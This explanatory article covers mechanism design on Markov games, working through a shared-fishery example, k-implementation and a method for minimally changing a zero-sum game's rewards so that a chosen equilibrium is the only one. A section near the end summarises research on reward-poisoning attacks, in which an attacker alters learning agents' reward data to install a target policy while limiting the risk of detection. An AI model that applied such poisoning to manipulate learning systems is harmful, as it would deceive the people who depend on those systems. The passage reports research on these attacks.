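# Mechanism design on Markov games: changing payoffs and rules so that a chosen outcome is an equilibrium

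## Background: Markov games, equilibria and what a designer can change

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. Auction formats and road tolls are both mechanisms. Most of the classical theory deals with situations that happen once, where the players choose and a rule turns their choices into results and payments. But many situations that people want to influence continue over time. For example, how much fishing crews catch this season affects how much they can catch next season.

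The usual model for such situations is the Markov game, in which the players' joint choices determine what each player earns now and which situation they face next. Incentives are harder to reason about here than in a one-move game, because a payment in one situation changes the value of every choice that makes that situation more or less likely. A bonus for careful fishing rewards a crew today and also gives it a reason to keep the fishery open, since the crew can't earn bonuses once the fishery closes.

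The designer is whoever changes the game. Authors tend to call the designer a principal when its payments to the players are subtracted from its own reward, and a mediator when it advises the players or acts for them. The target is the outcome, or the set of policies, that the designer wants to be an equilibrium.

### The Markov game

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 under the name "stochastic games". Reinforcement learning researchers mostly say "Markov game", and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats the two names as synonyms. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* by Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) defines the game by six components: the number of players $n$; a finite set of states; a set of actions for each player; transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is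 the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players take the joint action $a$ in state $s$; a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each player $i$; and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$.

In each period, the players see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously and collect their rewards. The next state is then drawn at random according to $P$. A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, and one with only one state is a repeated game.

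The discount factor $\gamma$ measures patience. A reward $t$ periods from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a reward of 1 in every period forever, starting today, is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do, or with what probabilities, in each state. Once every player has a policy, each state has a definite value for each player, namely the discounted reward that the player can expect from there on. Writing $\pi$ for all the policies together, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

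$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the reward at the current step. The second is the continuation value, the discounted reward the player expects from the next step on. Almost everything a designer does in a Markov game affects players through the continuation value.

Take a fishery that two crews share. When stocks are healthy, each crew either restrains itself or grabs what it can, with these rewards (row crew first):

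| | Other crew restrains | Other crew grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2; fishery stays open | 0, 5; fishery closes |
| **Grab** | 5, 0; fishery closes | 2, 2; fishery closes |

A closure lasts one period, during which nobody makes a choice or earns anything, and then the fishery reopens. The discount factor is 0.9.

If both crews always restrain, the value of the open fishery to each crew solves $V = 2 + 0.9V$, which gives 20. The closed fishery is worth $0.9\times 20 = 18$, because the same rewards start one period later. If both always grab, each earns 2 only every other period, and the open fishery is worth $2/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 10.5. Social welfare, the sum of the players' rewards, is 40 in the first case and about 21 in the second. Mutual grabbing and mutual restraint give each crew the same reward while the fishery is open, so the whole loss comes from the closures.

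### Which outcomes are stable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a game that unfolds over time, a strategy can be much more general than a policy because it can depend on the whole history of play. This lets players threaten to respond to each other's actions. The Nash condition only rules out gains measured from the start of play, so an equilibrium can rely on a threat that no player would want to carry out if the occasion arose.

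Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state. This means that, for every player $i$ and every state $s$, $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ must be at least as large as the value player $i$ would get from $s$ by switching to any other policy while the other players keep theirs.

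Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give both practical and principled reasons for restricting players to strategies that depend only on the current state, even when they can remember the past. The restriction often cuts a large set of equilibria down to a few, leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data, and makes models easy to simulate. They also regard such strategies as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and as an expression of the idea that bygones are bygones: players should act the same way in two situations that offer the same choices and prospects, however they got there. They report Ariel Rubinstein's objection that these strategies imply oddly passive beliefs. For example, if a bargainer has demanded 60% seventeen times in a row, the opponent still expects a demand of 50% next. Maskin and Tirole reply that such a story is really about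 players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the right version of the concept for that case lets beliefs respond to behaviour.

A designer who assumes that crews respond only to the current state may pay for restraint that the crews could have sustained by themselves. Crews that remember past actions could do so with trigger strategies, which answer a grab with retaliation. The assumption is also a modelling choice that the designer can't enforce.

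Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. Deng and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is complete for PPAD, the complexity class that also contains the search for a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. They conclude that a fast general algorithm is unlikely. Mechanism design mostly avoids this difficulty because the designer starts with a target and only has to check that it is an equilibrium, which is far easier.

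### The one-step deviation test

Checking still looks laborious at first, because a player can depart from a policy in endless ways: once, every third period, for ever, or only after certain events. The one-step deviation test removes nearly all of this work. For each player, state and action, suppose that the player takes that action now and goes back to the target policy from the next period on. The payoff from doing so is

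$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where the expectations run over what the other players do and over chance. If $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$ never exceeds $V_i^{\pi}(s)$, then no deviation of any length is profitable, and the target is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The designer solves one set of linear equations for the values and then checks a finite list of inequalities.

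Deng and colleagues prove the equivalence roughly as follows. When the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces a single-agent decision problem. An operation takes any guess at the values of the states and replaces each value with the best available sum of today's reward and the discounted guess for tomorrow. If it is applied to two guesses, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses. The operation therefore has exactly one fixed point, which is the value of behaving optimally. If no one-step deviation helps, the operation leaves $V_i^{\pi}$ unchanged, so $V_i^{\pi}$ is that fixed point and the target policy is optimal for player $i$.

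The lecture notes *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) give a version for strategies that depend on history, with a proof that shows more plainly why long deviations add nothing. Suppose some long deviation gained an amount $\varepsilon$. Because the distant future counts for little, the player could return to the original strategy at some late date and lose less than half of $\varepsilon$. The shortened deviation still gains more than half of $\varepsilon$, and it has a last step. By assumption no one-step deviation helps, so undoing that last step does not lower the player's payoff. The same holds for each earlier step in turn, until the player is back to the original strategy. The original strategy is therefore at least as good as a deviation that was supposed to beat it, which is a contradiction. The argument needs events in the far future to matter less and less,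 a condition called continuity at infinity. Discounting guarantees it as long as rewards are bounded.

In the fishery, the test requires only one comparison, because the crews are symmetric and have no choice to make in the closed state. In the open state, restraint is worth $2+0.9\times 20=20$. A crew that grabs once and then returns to restraint gets $5+0.9\times 18=21.2$. This is 1.2 more, so mutual restraint is not a Markov perfect equilibrium.

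The gain of 1.2 is the extra 3 that a crew gets by grabbing today, minus the 2 lost to the closure next period, which is worth 1.8 now. In general the gain is $3-2\gamma$, which is positive at every discount factor, so a one-period closure cannot deter state-only players from grabbing, however patient they are. Mutual grabbing does pass the test. If one crew grabs, the fishery closes whatever the other does, and grabbing yields the other crew 2 while restraint yields 0. When each crew follows its own interest, both end up worse off than they could be together, which game theorists call a social dilemma.

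### Building a game and changing one

In classical mechanism design, the designer writes the whole game. Garrido-Merchán describes this as inverting the usual question, so that the behaviour is specified and the game is the unknown. The textbook example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid wins and leaves a surplus of 3. A bid of 12 wins at the same price, so overbidding gains nothing, while a bid of 5 loses the auction and the surplus. If the bidder values the item at only 5, an honest bid loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a bid of 8 wins at a loss of 2. Since the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, an honest bid is best whatever the rivals do. A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth, or following the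 recommendation, is in each player's interest.

Often a designer cannot rewrite the game and can only add to it, taking the players, their actions and their existing rewards as given. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, mention a network manager who cannot rewrite the communication protocols and a broker who cannot change the rules of somebody else's auction. A toll is a familiar example of such an addition, since it leaves the roads and the drivers unchanged. In Garrido-Merchán's example, traffic chooses between a road that always costs 1 and a road that costs $x$ when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it. Everybody takes the second road because it never costs more than the first, and so everybody has a cost of 1. With a toll of $x$ on the second road, drivers compare $2x$ with 1, half of them switch, and the average cost of travel, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75.

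Most work on Markov games concerns changes of this second kind, though designers differ in what they can control. Some can change the rewards by adding payments or fines, and some can change the transitions, which determine what follows from an action. Others can change what the players know, or let them sign a contract, a binding rule, fixed before play, that makes payments depend on what happens. Payments also differ in when they are due. On-path payments are due when the players follow the target, so the designer keeps paying them for as long as the scheme works. Off-path payments are due only if a player departs from the target, so a scheme that works never triggers them.

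Results in this field offer different guarantees, which is easy to miss because authors describe all of them as "implementing" an outcome. The weakest guarantee is that the target is an equilibrium. Players who expect one another to follow it have no reason to deviate, but the game may have other equilibria, and the result gives players no way to know which one to expect. A stronger guarantee is that the target is the only equilibrium. Players who reach an equilibrium will then follow the target, but how they reach it remains open. The strongest guarantee is that following the target is a dominant strategy for each player, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Players then don't need to predict one another, and even those learning by trial and error, such as the no-regret learners of later work, have a fixed best strategy to find.

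One would expect the strongest promise to cost the most. In a one-shot game it often costs nothing extra.

### The one-shot benchmark: k-implementation

Monderer and Tennenholtz study a designer who cannot forbid actions, impose fines or force anyone to do anything. The designer can observe the players' actions and promise non-negative payments that depend on them, and the players believe these promises will be kept. The designer assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. An outcome has a k-implementation if some set of promises leads such players to it while the designer actually pays out no more than $k$.

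Their opening example has two agents who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The designer wants them to choose different providers, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast and agent 2 10 if both choose slow.

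Agent 1 now does better with fast whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 rather than 4 if agent 2 is on fast and 6 rather than 2 if agent 2 is on slow. Agent 2 does better with slow whatever agent 1 does, getting 4 rather than 3 if agent 1 is on fast and 12 rather than 6 if agent 1 is on slow. So agent 1 goes to the fast provider and agent 2 to the slow one, and the designer doesn't have to pay out on either promise. The designer has made one of the game's two pure equilibria dominant (the other has the agents the other way round) without spending anything.

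The general theorem covers any finite game in which each player has at least two strategies. Let $U_i$ be player $i$'s payoff, let $z$ be the target, and write $z_{-i}$ for what the target prescribes to everybody except $i$. The lowest cost of making the target dominant is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big),$$

the sum over players of the most that each could gain by departing from the target alone.

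The proof is short. If $z_i$ is to be dominant, it must in particular be a best answer when everybody else follows the target. So at the target the designer has to pay player $i$ at least the player's best gain from deviating, and no scheme can cost less than the formula. To reach that figure, pay player $i$ nothing unless it plays $z_i$. If it does play $z_i$ while the others play $x_{-i}$, pay it

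$$t_i(z_i,x_{-i})=\max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i,x_{-i})-U_i(z_i,x_{-i})\big)+\delta(x_{-i}).$$

The first term pays the player exactly what it loses by not choosing its best response to $x_{-i}$, so $z_i$ is never worse than any other choice. The second term, $\delta$, is a small extra payment that is zero when the others follow the target and positive for at least one other combination of their choices. It makes $z_i$ strictly better in at least one case, as dominance requires, without adding to the payment at the target. The designer therefore pays exactly the sum in the formula.

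A target is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player gains by deviating alone, which is when every term in the sum is zero. It follows that an outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if the designer can make it dominant at zero realised cost, and this corollary makes the paper a benchmark. The designer makes an existing equilibrium dominant by promising payments that never fall due.

The word "realised" matters because the designer must be able to pay if the agents don't choose as intended. In the example, it could owe 10, and one confused agent is enough to make it pay. The scheme also relies on the agents not coordinating. If both choose the fast provider, they collect 16 between them, compared with 10 when they split up, and the designer pays the difference. Both would be better off if they agreed to share that difference. Dominance does not rule out such a deal because it concerns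 players who move separately.

The theorem has other limits that matter once the game has states. If the target involves randomising, the designer must be able to observe the probabilities themselves, as a system administrator can when users submit their programs for inspection. If the designer would accept any outcome in a set, finding the cheapest scheme is NP-hard in general. If preferences are private, the method can fail however much the designer pays, because the designer sees only actions and may need to pay one type of player more than another for the same action.

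### What it takes to keep the fishery open

The formula can be applied first to a fishery that operates for only one day. If the other crew shows restraint, a crew gets 5 by grabbing and 2 by showing restraint, so each crew's best gain from deviating is 3. A designer who can only add payments must therefore spend 6 to get mutual restraint. A designer who can impose fines needs a fine of 3 per grab to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and collects nothing when both crews comply.

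In the Markov game, a crew that grabs loses future rewards because of the closure that follows. Its net gain from one grab is therefore only 1.2, and a fine of 1.2 suffices. (At exactly 1.2 the crews are indifferent, and anything more makes restraint strictly better.) By the one-step test, no more complicated deviation is profitable either. For example, a crew that pays the fine and grabs at every opening, while the other restrains, earns 3.8 every other period, which is worth $3.8/0.19=20$, the same as restraint. A designer who looked only at the reward table and ignored the closures would set the fine at two and a half times the necessary amount.

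If fines are impossible, the designer can pay each crew a bonus $b$ for every period of restraint. A crew that grabs loses the bonus today and again next period, when the fishery is closed and no bonus is paid. The total loss, $b+0.9b=1.9b$, must be at least the 1.2 gained by grabbing, so $b$ must be at least about 0.63. The bonus is about half the size of the fine, but the designer pays it to both crews in every period, whereas the crews never pay the fine if it works. The present value of the bonuses is 6.3 per crew, or 12.6 in all.

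No scheme of non-negative payments can do it for less than the bonus. Suppose "always restrain" and "always grab" are the two strategies in a one-shot game whose payoffs are the long-run values. If the other crew restrains, always grabbing is worth $5/0.19$, or about 26.3, compared with 20 for always restraining. Each crew can therefore gain at most 6.3 by deviating, and Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives a cost of 12.6, the same as the bonus.

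A designer with authority over the fishery can support mutual restraint without money by lengthening the closure. If a grab shuts the fishery for two periods, a deviating crew gets 5 now and the restraint stream, worth 20, three periods from now, for a total of $5+0.9^3\times 20=19.58$. This is less than the 20 it would get from continued restraint. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, and the fishery never closes as long as the crews keep to it.

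But the two-period closure deters grabbing only narrowly, and only if the crews are patient. The gain from grabbing is now $3-2\gamma-2\gamma^2$, which is positive when the discount factor is below about 0.82. At 0.8 the two-period closure fails, whereas a fine of 1.4 with the original one-period closure would still work. A designer unsure how much the players care about the future has reason to prefer the fine, with a safety margin added.

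All three schemes deliver only the weakest promise, that restraint is an equilibrium, because mutual grabbing remains one too. A crew that expects the other to grab still prefers to grab, since it gets 2 on the day instead of nothing and the closure comes either way. A fine of 1.2 only reduces that advantage to 0.8, and mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium for any fine or bonus up to 2. It also remains one under the longer closure, where it is worth about 7.4 to each crew instead of 10.5. If the crews start out suspicious of each other, a designer who sets the fine at 1.2 may collect fines forever without the crews ever holding back.

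Raising the fine above 3 fixes this. Grabbing then loses money that same day, whatever the other crew does, and also closes the fishery, so restraint is best against every policy that depends only on the state. Any fine above about 2.2 is enough, but between 2 and that threshold the game still has equilibria in which both crews randomise.

Restraint is harder to make dominant when crews can react to the past. For example, a crew might restrain today, then restrain for ever if its neighbour grabs now and grab for ever if its neighbour restrains. Against this crew, grabbing once and then restraining is worth 21.2 minus the fine, while always restraining is worth 2. Only a fine of 19.2 or more therefore makes restraint best against every possible behaviour. Nobody would set a fine with such a crew in mind, but the example shows how demanding "whatever the others do" can be in a game with memory,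 and why it matters whether a theorem about dominance covers only policies or all strategies.

A designer who can't impose fines can strengthen the incentive to restrain by using the idea behind k-implementation. The designer keeps the two-period closure, which already makes restraint an equilibrium, and promises 4 to any crew that restrains while the other grabs. Against a grabber, a crew now gets 4 from restraining and 2 from grabbing, and the one-step test confirms that restraint is best against every state-only policy. If both crews restrain, the designer pays nothing. The crews also can't profit by staging a grab to collect the payment, because they would get 9 between them followed by two periods with no payoff, while three periods of restraint are worth 10.84 to them jointly.

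## Rewriting the rewards of a zero-sum Markov game at the lowest cost

A fine of 1.2 made restraint an equilibrium of the fishery, but mutual grabbing remained one too. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder problem of making the target the only Markov perfect equilibrium of the changed game. The target can also be random, such as playing each of three actions a third of the time. But the paper covers only two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

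No change to such a game can raise social welfare, because the rewards always add up to zero. The designer's reasons have to come from outside. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two companies, SpringRow and SpringCol, bottle water from the same spring, and each can pollute it or keep it clean. SpringRow has a filter that copes unless both pollute. SpringCol has no filter, so its water is good only if neither pollutes. If only one company's water is good, that company takes the whole market, and otherwise they split it. SpringRow's advantage over its rival is then:

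| | SpringCol pollutes | SpringCol keeps clean |
|---|---|---|
| **SpringRow pollutes** | 0 | 1 |
| **SpringRow keeps clean** | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium has each company polluting half the time, SpringRow to spoil its rival's product and SpringCol to overwhelm the filter. A government that wants a clean spring can change the top-right entry from 1 to −0.01 by making SpringRow pay SpringCol 1.01 whenever SpringRow alone pollutes. The only equilibrium is then for both companies to keep the spring clean. Fining whichever company pollutes alone would also work, but it changes two entries, which doubles the cost under the paper's cost function. The lowest-cost design penalizes only SpringRow because the cost function ignores fairness.

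In the general problem, the game lasts $H$ periods, the players add up their rewards without discounting, and rewards and policies may differ from period to period. The designer knows the original rewards $R^\circ$ and the transition probabilities $P$ and can change only the rewards. It chooses a target pair of policies $(p,q)$, a range for the value of the game to player 1, and a cost function $\ell$, and then looks for

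$$\inf_R\ \ell(R,R^\circ)\quad\text{such that } (p,q)\text{ is the unique Markov perfect equilibrium},\quad \underline v\le v\le\overline v,\quad |R|\le b,$$

where $v$ is the value and $b$ is the largest reward allowed.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the players have little reason to prefer one to another, but the designer wants particular behaviour. If the target is the only equilibrium, players will find it whatever method they use to solve the game.

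### When the target is the only equilibrium

Consider a single period first. The entry $R_{ij}$ is what player 2 pays player 1 when they choose actions $i$ and $j$. Let $I$ be the set of actions that player 1 uses under the target and $J$ the set that player 2 uses. Wu and colleagues prove that $(p,q)$ is the unique equilibrium exactly when $R$ meets two conditions. The first concerns what each action earns against the other player's target strategy:

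$$(Rq)_i=v\ \ (i\in I),\qquad (Rq)_i<v\ \ (i\notin I),\qquad (p^\top R)_j=v\ \ (j\in J),\qquad (p^\top R)_j>v\ \ (j\notin J).$$

In words, all the actions that a player uses earn the same, and every unused action earns strictly less. (Player 2 pays, so for player 2 a larger number is worse.)

This makes the target an equilibrium but doesn't make it the only one. In a table full of zeros, for example, two players who each mix evenly over two actions satisfy the condition, and so does every other mixture of those actions. The second condition rules this out by requiring the matrix

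$$\begin{bmatrix}R_{IJ}&-\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^\top&0\end{bmatrix}$$

to be invertible, where $R_{IJ}$ is the part of the table that the target uses. The matrix comes from the equations that player 2's probabilities must solve: every action in $I$ earns $v$, and the probabilities add up to one. If the matrix is invertible, these equations have only one solution. If it isn't, player 2 can shift a little probability between its actions without changing what any of player 1's used actions earn. When the shift is small enough, player 1's unused actions remain worse, so the shifted strategy gives a second equilibrium.

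An invertible matrix has to be square, so both players must mix over the same number of actions. Suppose player 1 mixes over two actions and player 2 over three. Player 2's three probabilities have to satisfy only two equations, one making them sum to one and the other making player 1's two actions earn the same. This leaves a line of solutions, and changing the rewards can't remove it because there are still more probabilities than equations. A pure target, in which each player uses one action, always meets the requirement of equal numbers.

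The feasibility theorem for Markov games states that a suitable game exists if and only if the two players use the same number of actions as each other in every state and period, and the designer's value range includes some number strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$. These conditions don't depend on the transitions. If the designer accepts any value, even a very small reward bound rules out no targets.

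The proof builds a game for any permitted target from what Wu and colleagues call extended rock-paper-scissors. The actions the target uses form a cycle, in which each one loses to the next and beats the one after that. When action $i$ meets action $j$ in either of these pairings, the stake is $c/(p_iq_j)$, where the constant $c$ keeps the stakes at or below 1. Against $q$, action $i$ has probability $q_{i+1}$ of meeting the action that beats it, and it then loses $c/(p_iq_{i+1})$, so its average loss is $c/p_i$. By the same arithmetic, its average gain is also $c/p_i$, and the two cancel. A player who chooses an action outside the target's while the other does not loses 1. If each player uses three actions with equal probability, this is ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

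The designer can put such a table in every state, and add the same constant to all of them if it wants a value other than zero. All states in a given period are then worth the same, so the continuation value no longer depends on what the players do, and each stage becomes a separate one-shot game. This construction shows that a solution exists, but its cost is usually high because it replaces every reward in the game.

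### Relaxing the problem and perturbing the answer

To find a low-cost solution, the designer must search all reward tables that meet both conditions. The first condition is easy to handle because $p$ and $q$ are given and the unknown rewards and values enter it linearly. Invertibility is much harder to impose because it makes the problem nonconvex. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Relax and Perturb, first drops the invertibility condition and then restores invertibility afterwards.

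In the first step, the designer replaces "strictly less" with "less by at least a small margin $\iota$", lowers the reward bound by a small number $\lambda$, and minimises the cost subject to the resulting linear constraints. If the cost is a sum of absolute changes, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The second step adds $\varepsilon$ times the extended rock-paper-scissors table for the same target, with $\varepsilon$ drawn at random between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Every action in use earns zero on average in that table, so the addition preserves the equalities and the value. No entry changes by more than $\lambda$, so the rewards stay within the original bound. Because the matrix is singular for only finitely many values of $\varepsilon$, a random draw makes it invertible with probability 1.

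The published guarantee needs a small correction when the target leaves some actions unused. A negative $\varepsilon$ makes those actions more attractive, and if $|\varepsilon| > \iota$, one of them can become profitable, which destroys the equilibrium. Keeping $\lambda$ below $\iota$ prevents this, as does drawing only positive values of $\varepsilon$, which widen the gap.

The cost approaches the optimum as the two margins shrink. If the cost is based on absolute changes to the rewards, the excess is at most proportional to the larger margin. Often no design reaches the optimum exactly. In the bottled-water game, any transfer above 1 works, but a transfer of exactly 1 leaves SpringRow indifferent and creates a second equilibrium. The figure of 1.01 comes from a default margin of 0.01 in the paper's code.

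### Several stages at once

In a Markov game, the designer applies the two conditions to rewards and continuation values together, that is, to the table

$$Q_h(s)=R_h(s)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s)\,v_{h+1}(s')$$

for every state $s$ and period $h$, where $v_{h+1}(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ in the next period. These are Bellman equations, and they tie the stages together. Because the designer knows the transitions and has fixed the target, the equations are linear in the rewards and values, so one program can cover the whole game. The random perturbation then goes into each stage separately.

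Because the stages are linked, the designer can deter an action by lowering either its immediate reward or the rewards in the states it leads to. The designer doesn't have this choice in a one-shot game.

Wu and colleagues remark that, if there is no value range and the cost is a sum over states and periods, the designer can solve the stages one by one, starting with the last. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn against this method in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, because backward induction fixes the later stages first and then has to work around them. Suppose a game can start in state A or state B. In both, player 1 has a tempting action that leads to state X, where it collects 1, while the target action leads to a state worth nothing. Working backwards, the designer leaves X alone, because nobody has a choice there, and then has to offset the temptation in A and again in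 B, at a total cost of just over 2. Cutting the reward in X by just over 1 would remove both temptations. With a tight reward bound, the method can fail even when a solution exists, because the later stages have made an action too attractive for any single reward to offset. Solving a single program over all stages avoids both problems.

### Paying once and paying every round

The cost function decides what "cheapest" means, and Wu and colleagues consider two versions. The one-time cost, $\sum_{ij}|R_{ij}-R^\circ_{ij}|$, adds up the changes to the published table, whether or not anyone ever plays the entries concerned. The per-round cost, which they call the forever cost, weights each change by how often it falls due under the target:

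$$\sum_{i,j}p_iq_j\,|R_{ij}-R^\circ_{ij}|.$$

For a pure target, the per-round cost can be zero. The designer leaves the reward at the target unchanged, lowers what player 1 would get by departing alone, and raises what player 2 would have to pay by departing alone. These changes affect only off-path payments, so in the bottled-water game the transfer of 1.01 never takes place as long as the spring stays clean. Zero cost requires that the value range include the target's existing reward and that the reward bound leave room on both sides of it.

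In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the designer can only add payments, so it can implement a pure target at zero cost only if the target is already an equilibrium. In the zero-sum Markov game setting, the designer can also take money from a player who deviates from the target.

A target policy that randomizes is rarely free to implement. The players eventually play every combination of the actions it uses, so the designer keeps paying for any change to the rewards for those combinations. Only changes to the rewards for combinations that include an unused action cost nothing during play.

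### What the tests show

The first test uses a simplified version of two-finger Morra. Each player shows one or two fingers, and player 1 wins the total if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Both players show one finger with probability 7/12 in equilibrium, and player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. Wu and colleagues kept the same strategies and asked for a value of zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}2.04&-2.86\\-2.86&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

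The one-time cost is about 0.33. The per-round cost is 1/12, the lowest possible, because making the game fair requires moving 1/12 per round from player 2 to player 1.

The second test starts from rock-paper-scissors-fire-water, a game with five actions. Fire beats the first three actions, and water beats only fire. In equilibrium, each player chooses fire and water with probability 1/3 each and the other three actions with probability 1/9 each. The aim was to change the game so that people could play it well by choosing uniformly at random. The algorithm raised the value of water's win over fire from 1 to 3, which changes two payoff entries by 2 each and costs 4. Replacing the game with rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, whose equilibrium is already uniform, would have cost 8.

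A third example shows that a designer gets only what it specifies. The classic form of two-finger Morra has four actions and infinitely many equilibria. The authors asked for uniform play and set no value range, and they got it at a cost of 4. But the new game is worth −0.25 to player 1, although the original was fair. Changing four entries by 1 each gives a fair game at the same cost. The changed entries are in bold below, and from the top row down they were 0, −2, 0 and 4:

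$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&-3&\mathbf{1}\\\mathbf{-3}&0&0&3\\3&\mathbf{1}&0&-4\\0&-3&\mathbf{3}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row and column of this table sums to zero, so uniform play is an equilibrium with value zero. It is the only equilibrium because the table satisfies the invertibility condition.

The speed tests used random one-shot games with up to 512 actions per player, and targets involving one, half or all of the actions. A laptop needed roughly 10 seconds for the largest games, whose payoff tables have 262,144 entries. The method was also efficient in tests of the Markov version with 10 states, two actions per player and up to 512 periods. The longest of these games has only 20,480 rewards, so the tests are better evidence of speed on games with many actions than on games with many states.

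Wu and colleagues checked that the modified games met the two conditions, which by their theorem is enough for uniqueness, but they didn't test whether people or learning programs would play the target. This is a serious question for random targets, because while player 2 follows $q$, player 1 earns the same from every action in use and so gains nothing by sticking to the probabilities in $p$. They point out that if both players use no-regret methods, under which average regret goes to zero, their average play over time converges to the target. That is good enough for a designer who wants all of its roads or advertising slots used in the right proportions over the long run, but the designer still can't tell what will happen in any particular round.

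### One learner, dominant strategies and attackers

Researchers had studied the single-agent version for years. In 2008, Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes wrote about it under the name "policy teaching", in which an interested party adds rewards to a Markov decision process so that an agent will adopt a desired policy. They also dealt with a teacher who doesn't know the agent's own rewards and must infer them from its responses, while Wu and colleagues' designer knows the game completely. A single agent is easier in other respects, because it always has a deterministic optimal policy and the teacher needn't consider what it expects anyone else to do. Garrido-Merchán describes reward design for one agent as mechanism design with one player, where the result is an optimum rather than an equilibrium.

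With several players, a designer can recover some of that simplicity by making the target dominant. Monderer and Tennenholtz's k-implementation does this for one-shot games, and *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies it to transport operators. The transfer in the bottled-water game happens to make keeping clean dominant for both companies. But dominance can't be used for the random targets that Wu and colleagues study, because a player who mixes over two actions can't strictly prefer each to the other.

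Much of the work on Markov games treats the designer as an attacker. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset whose rewards an attacker has altered. The attacker can make its target policy a dominant strategy in every state, sometimes with far smaller changes to the rewards than if it attacked each agent separately. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) shows how an attacker can make a pure target policy the unique equilibrium of a zero-sum game. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) continues the work on single learners.

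Such an attacker can use the 2024 algorithm as well as a government can, with the cost representing the risk of detection. Random targets even help the attacker, because most games have random equilibria and a modified game with a pure one might look suspicious. Agents that learn from data have some protection because they can't determine the rewards exactly. Wu and colleagues note that the games consistent with a noisy dataset will not in general share the same random equilibrium. An attacker can still install a pure target by leaving a margin for error, but it can install an exact mixture only if the players see the exact payoffs.

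### Beyond two players and zero-sum games

The 2024 method does not cover the fishery, because both crews can gain from restraint. It also does not cover the longer closure, which changed the transitions, not the rewards. Later work has removed the zero-sum restriction, but only by giving up either uniqueness or random targets.

McMahan and colleagues allow any number of players and general rewards. They ask for a strict equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off. Only pure strategies can form a strict Nash equilibrium, because of the indifference explained earlier. Random play can be strict if a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player its own part, as a traffic light does. A driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic sees red, so going is strictly better, and a driver who sees red does strictly better by stopping. They prove that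 a designer can make such a scheme strict exactly when, for every player, any two recommendations it might receive imply different odds for what the others will do. If players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, it is enough that, for each player, two of the recommendations differ in this way.

A strict equilibrium also holds when players ignore losses up to $\epsilon$, provided the loss from departing (the gap) is larger than $\epsilon$. With rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the largest gap the designer can create in a one-shot game with a pure target is $2B$.

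McMahan and colleagues argue that strictness makes behaviour predictable, because the designer can announce the target and the players can verify it. Their argument holds only if each player believes the others will comply. For example, with a fine of 1.5 in the fishery, mutual grabbing is also a strict equilibrium.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, keep the uniqueness requirement, consider only pure targets, and also require every reward to come from a finite list, such as grades from A to F or whole numbers of coins. For a zero-sum game, three values are necessary and sufficient: the target's reward, a lower one if player 1 deviates, and a higher one if player 2 does. In general games they make the target dominant, which takes only two values, one for complying and one for deviating.

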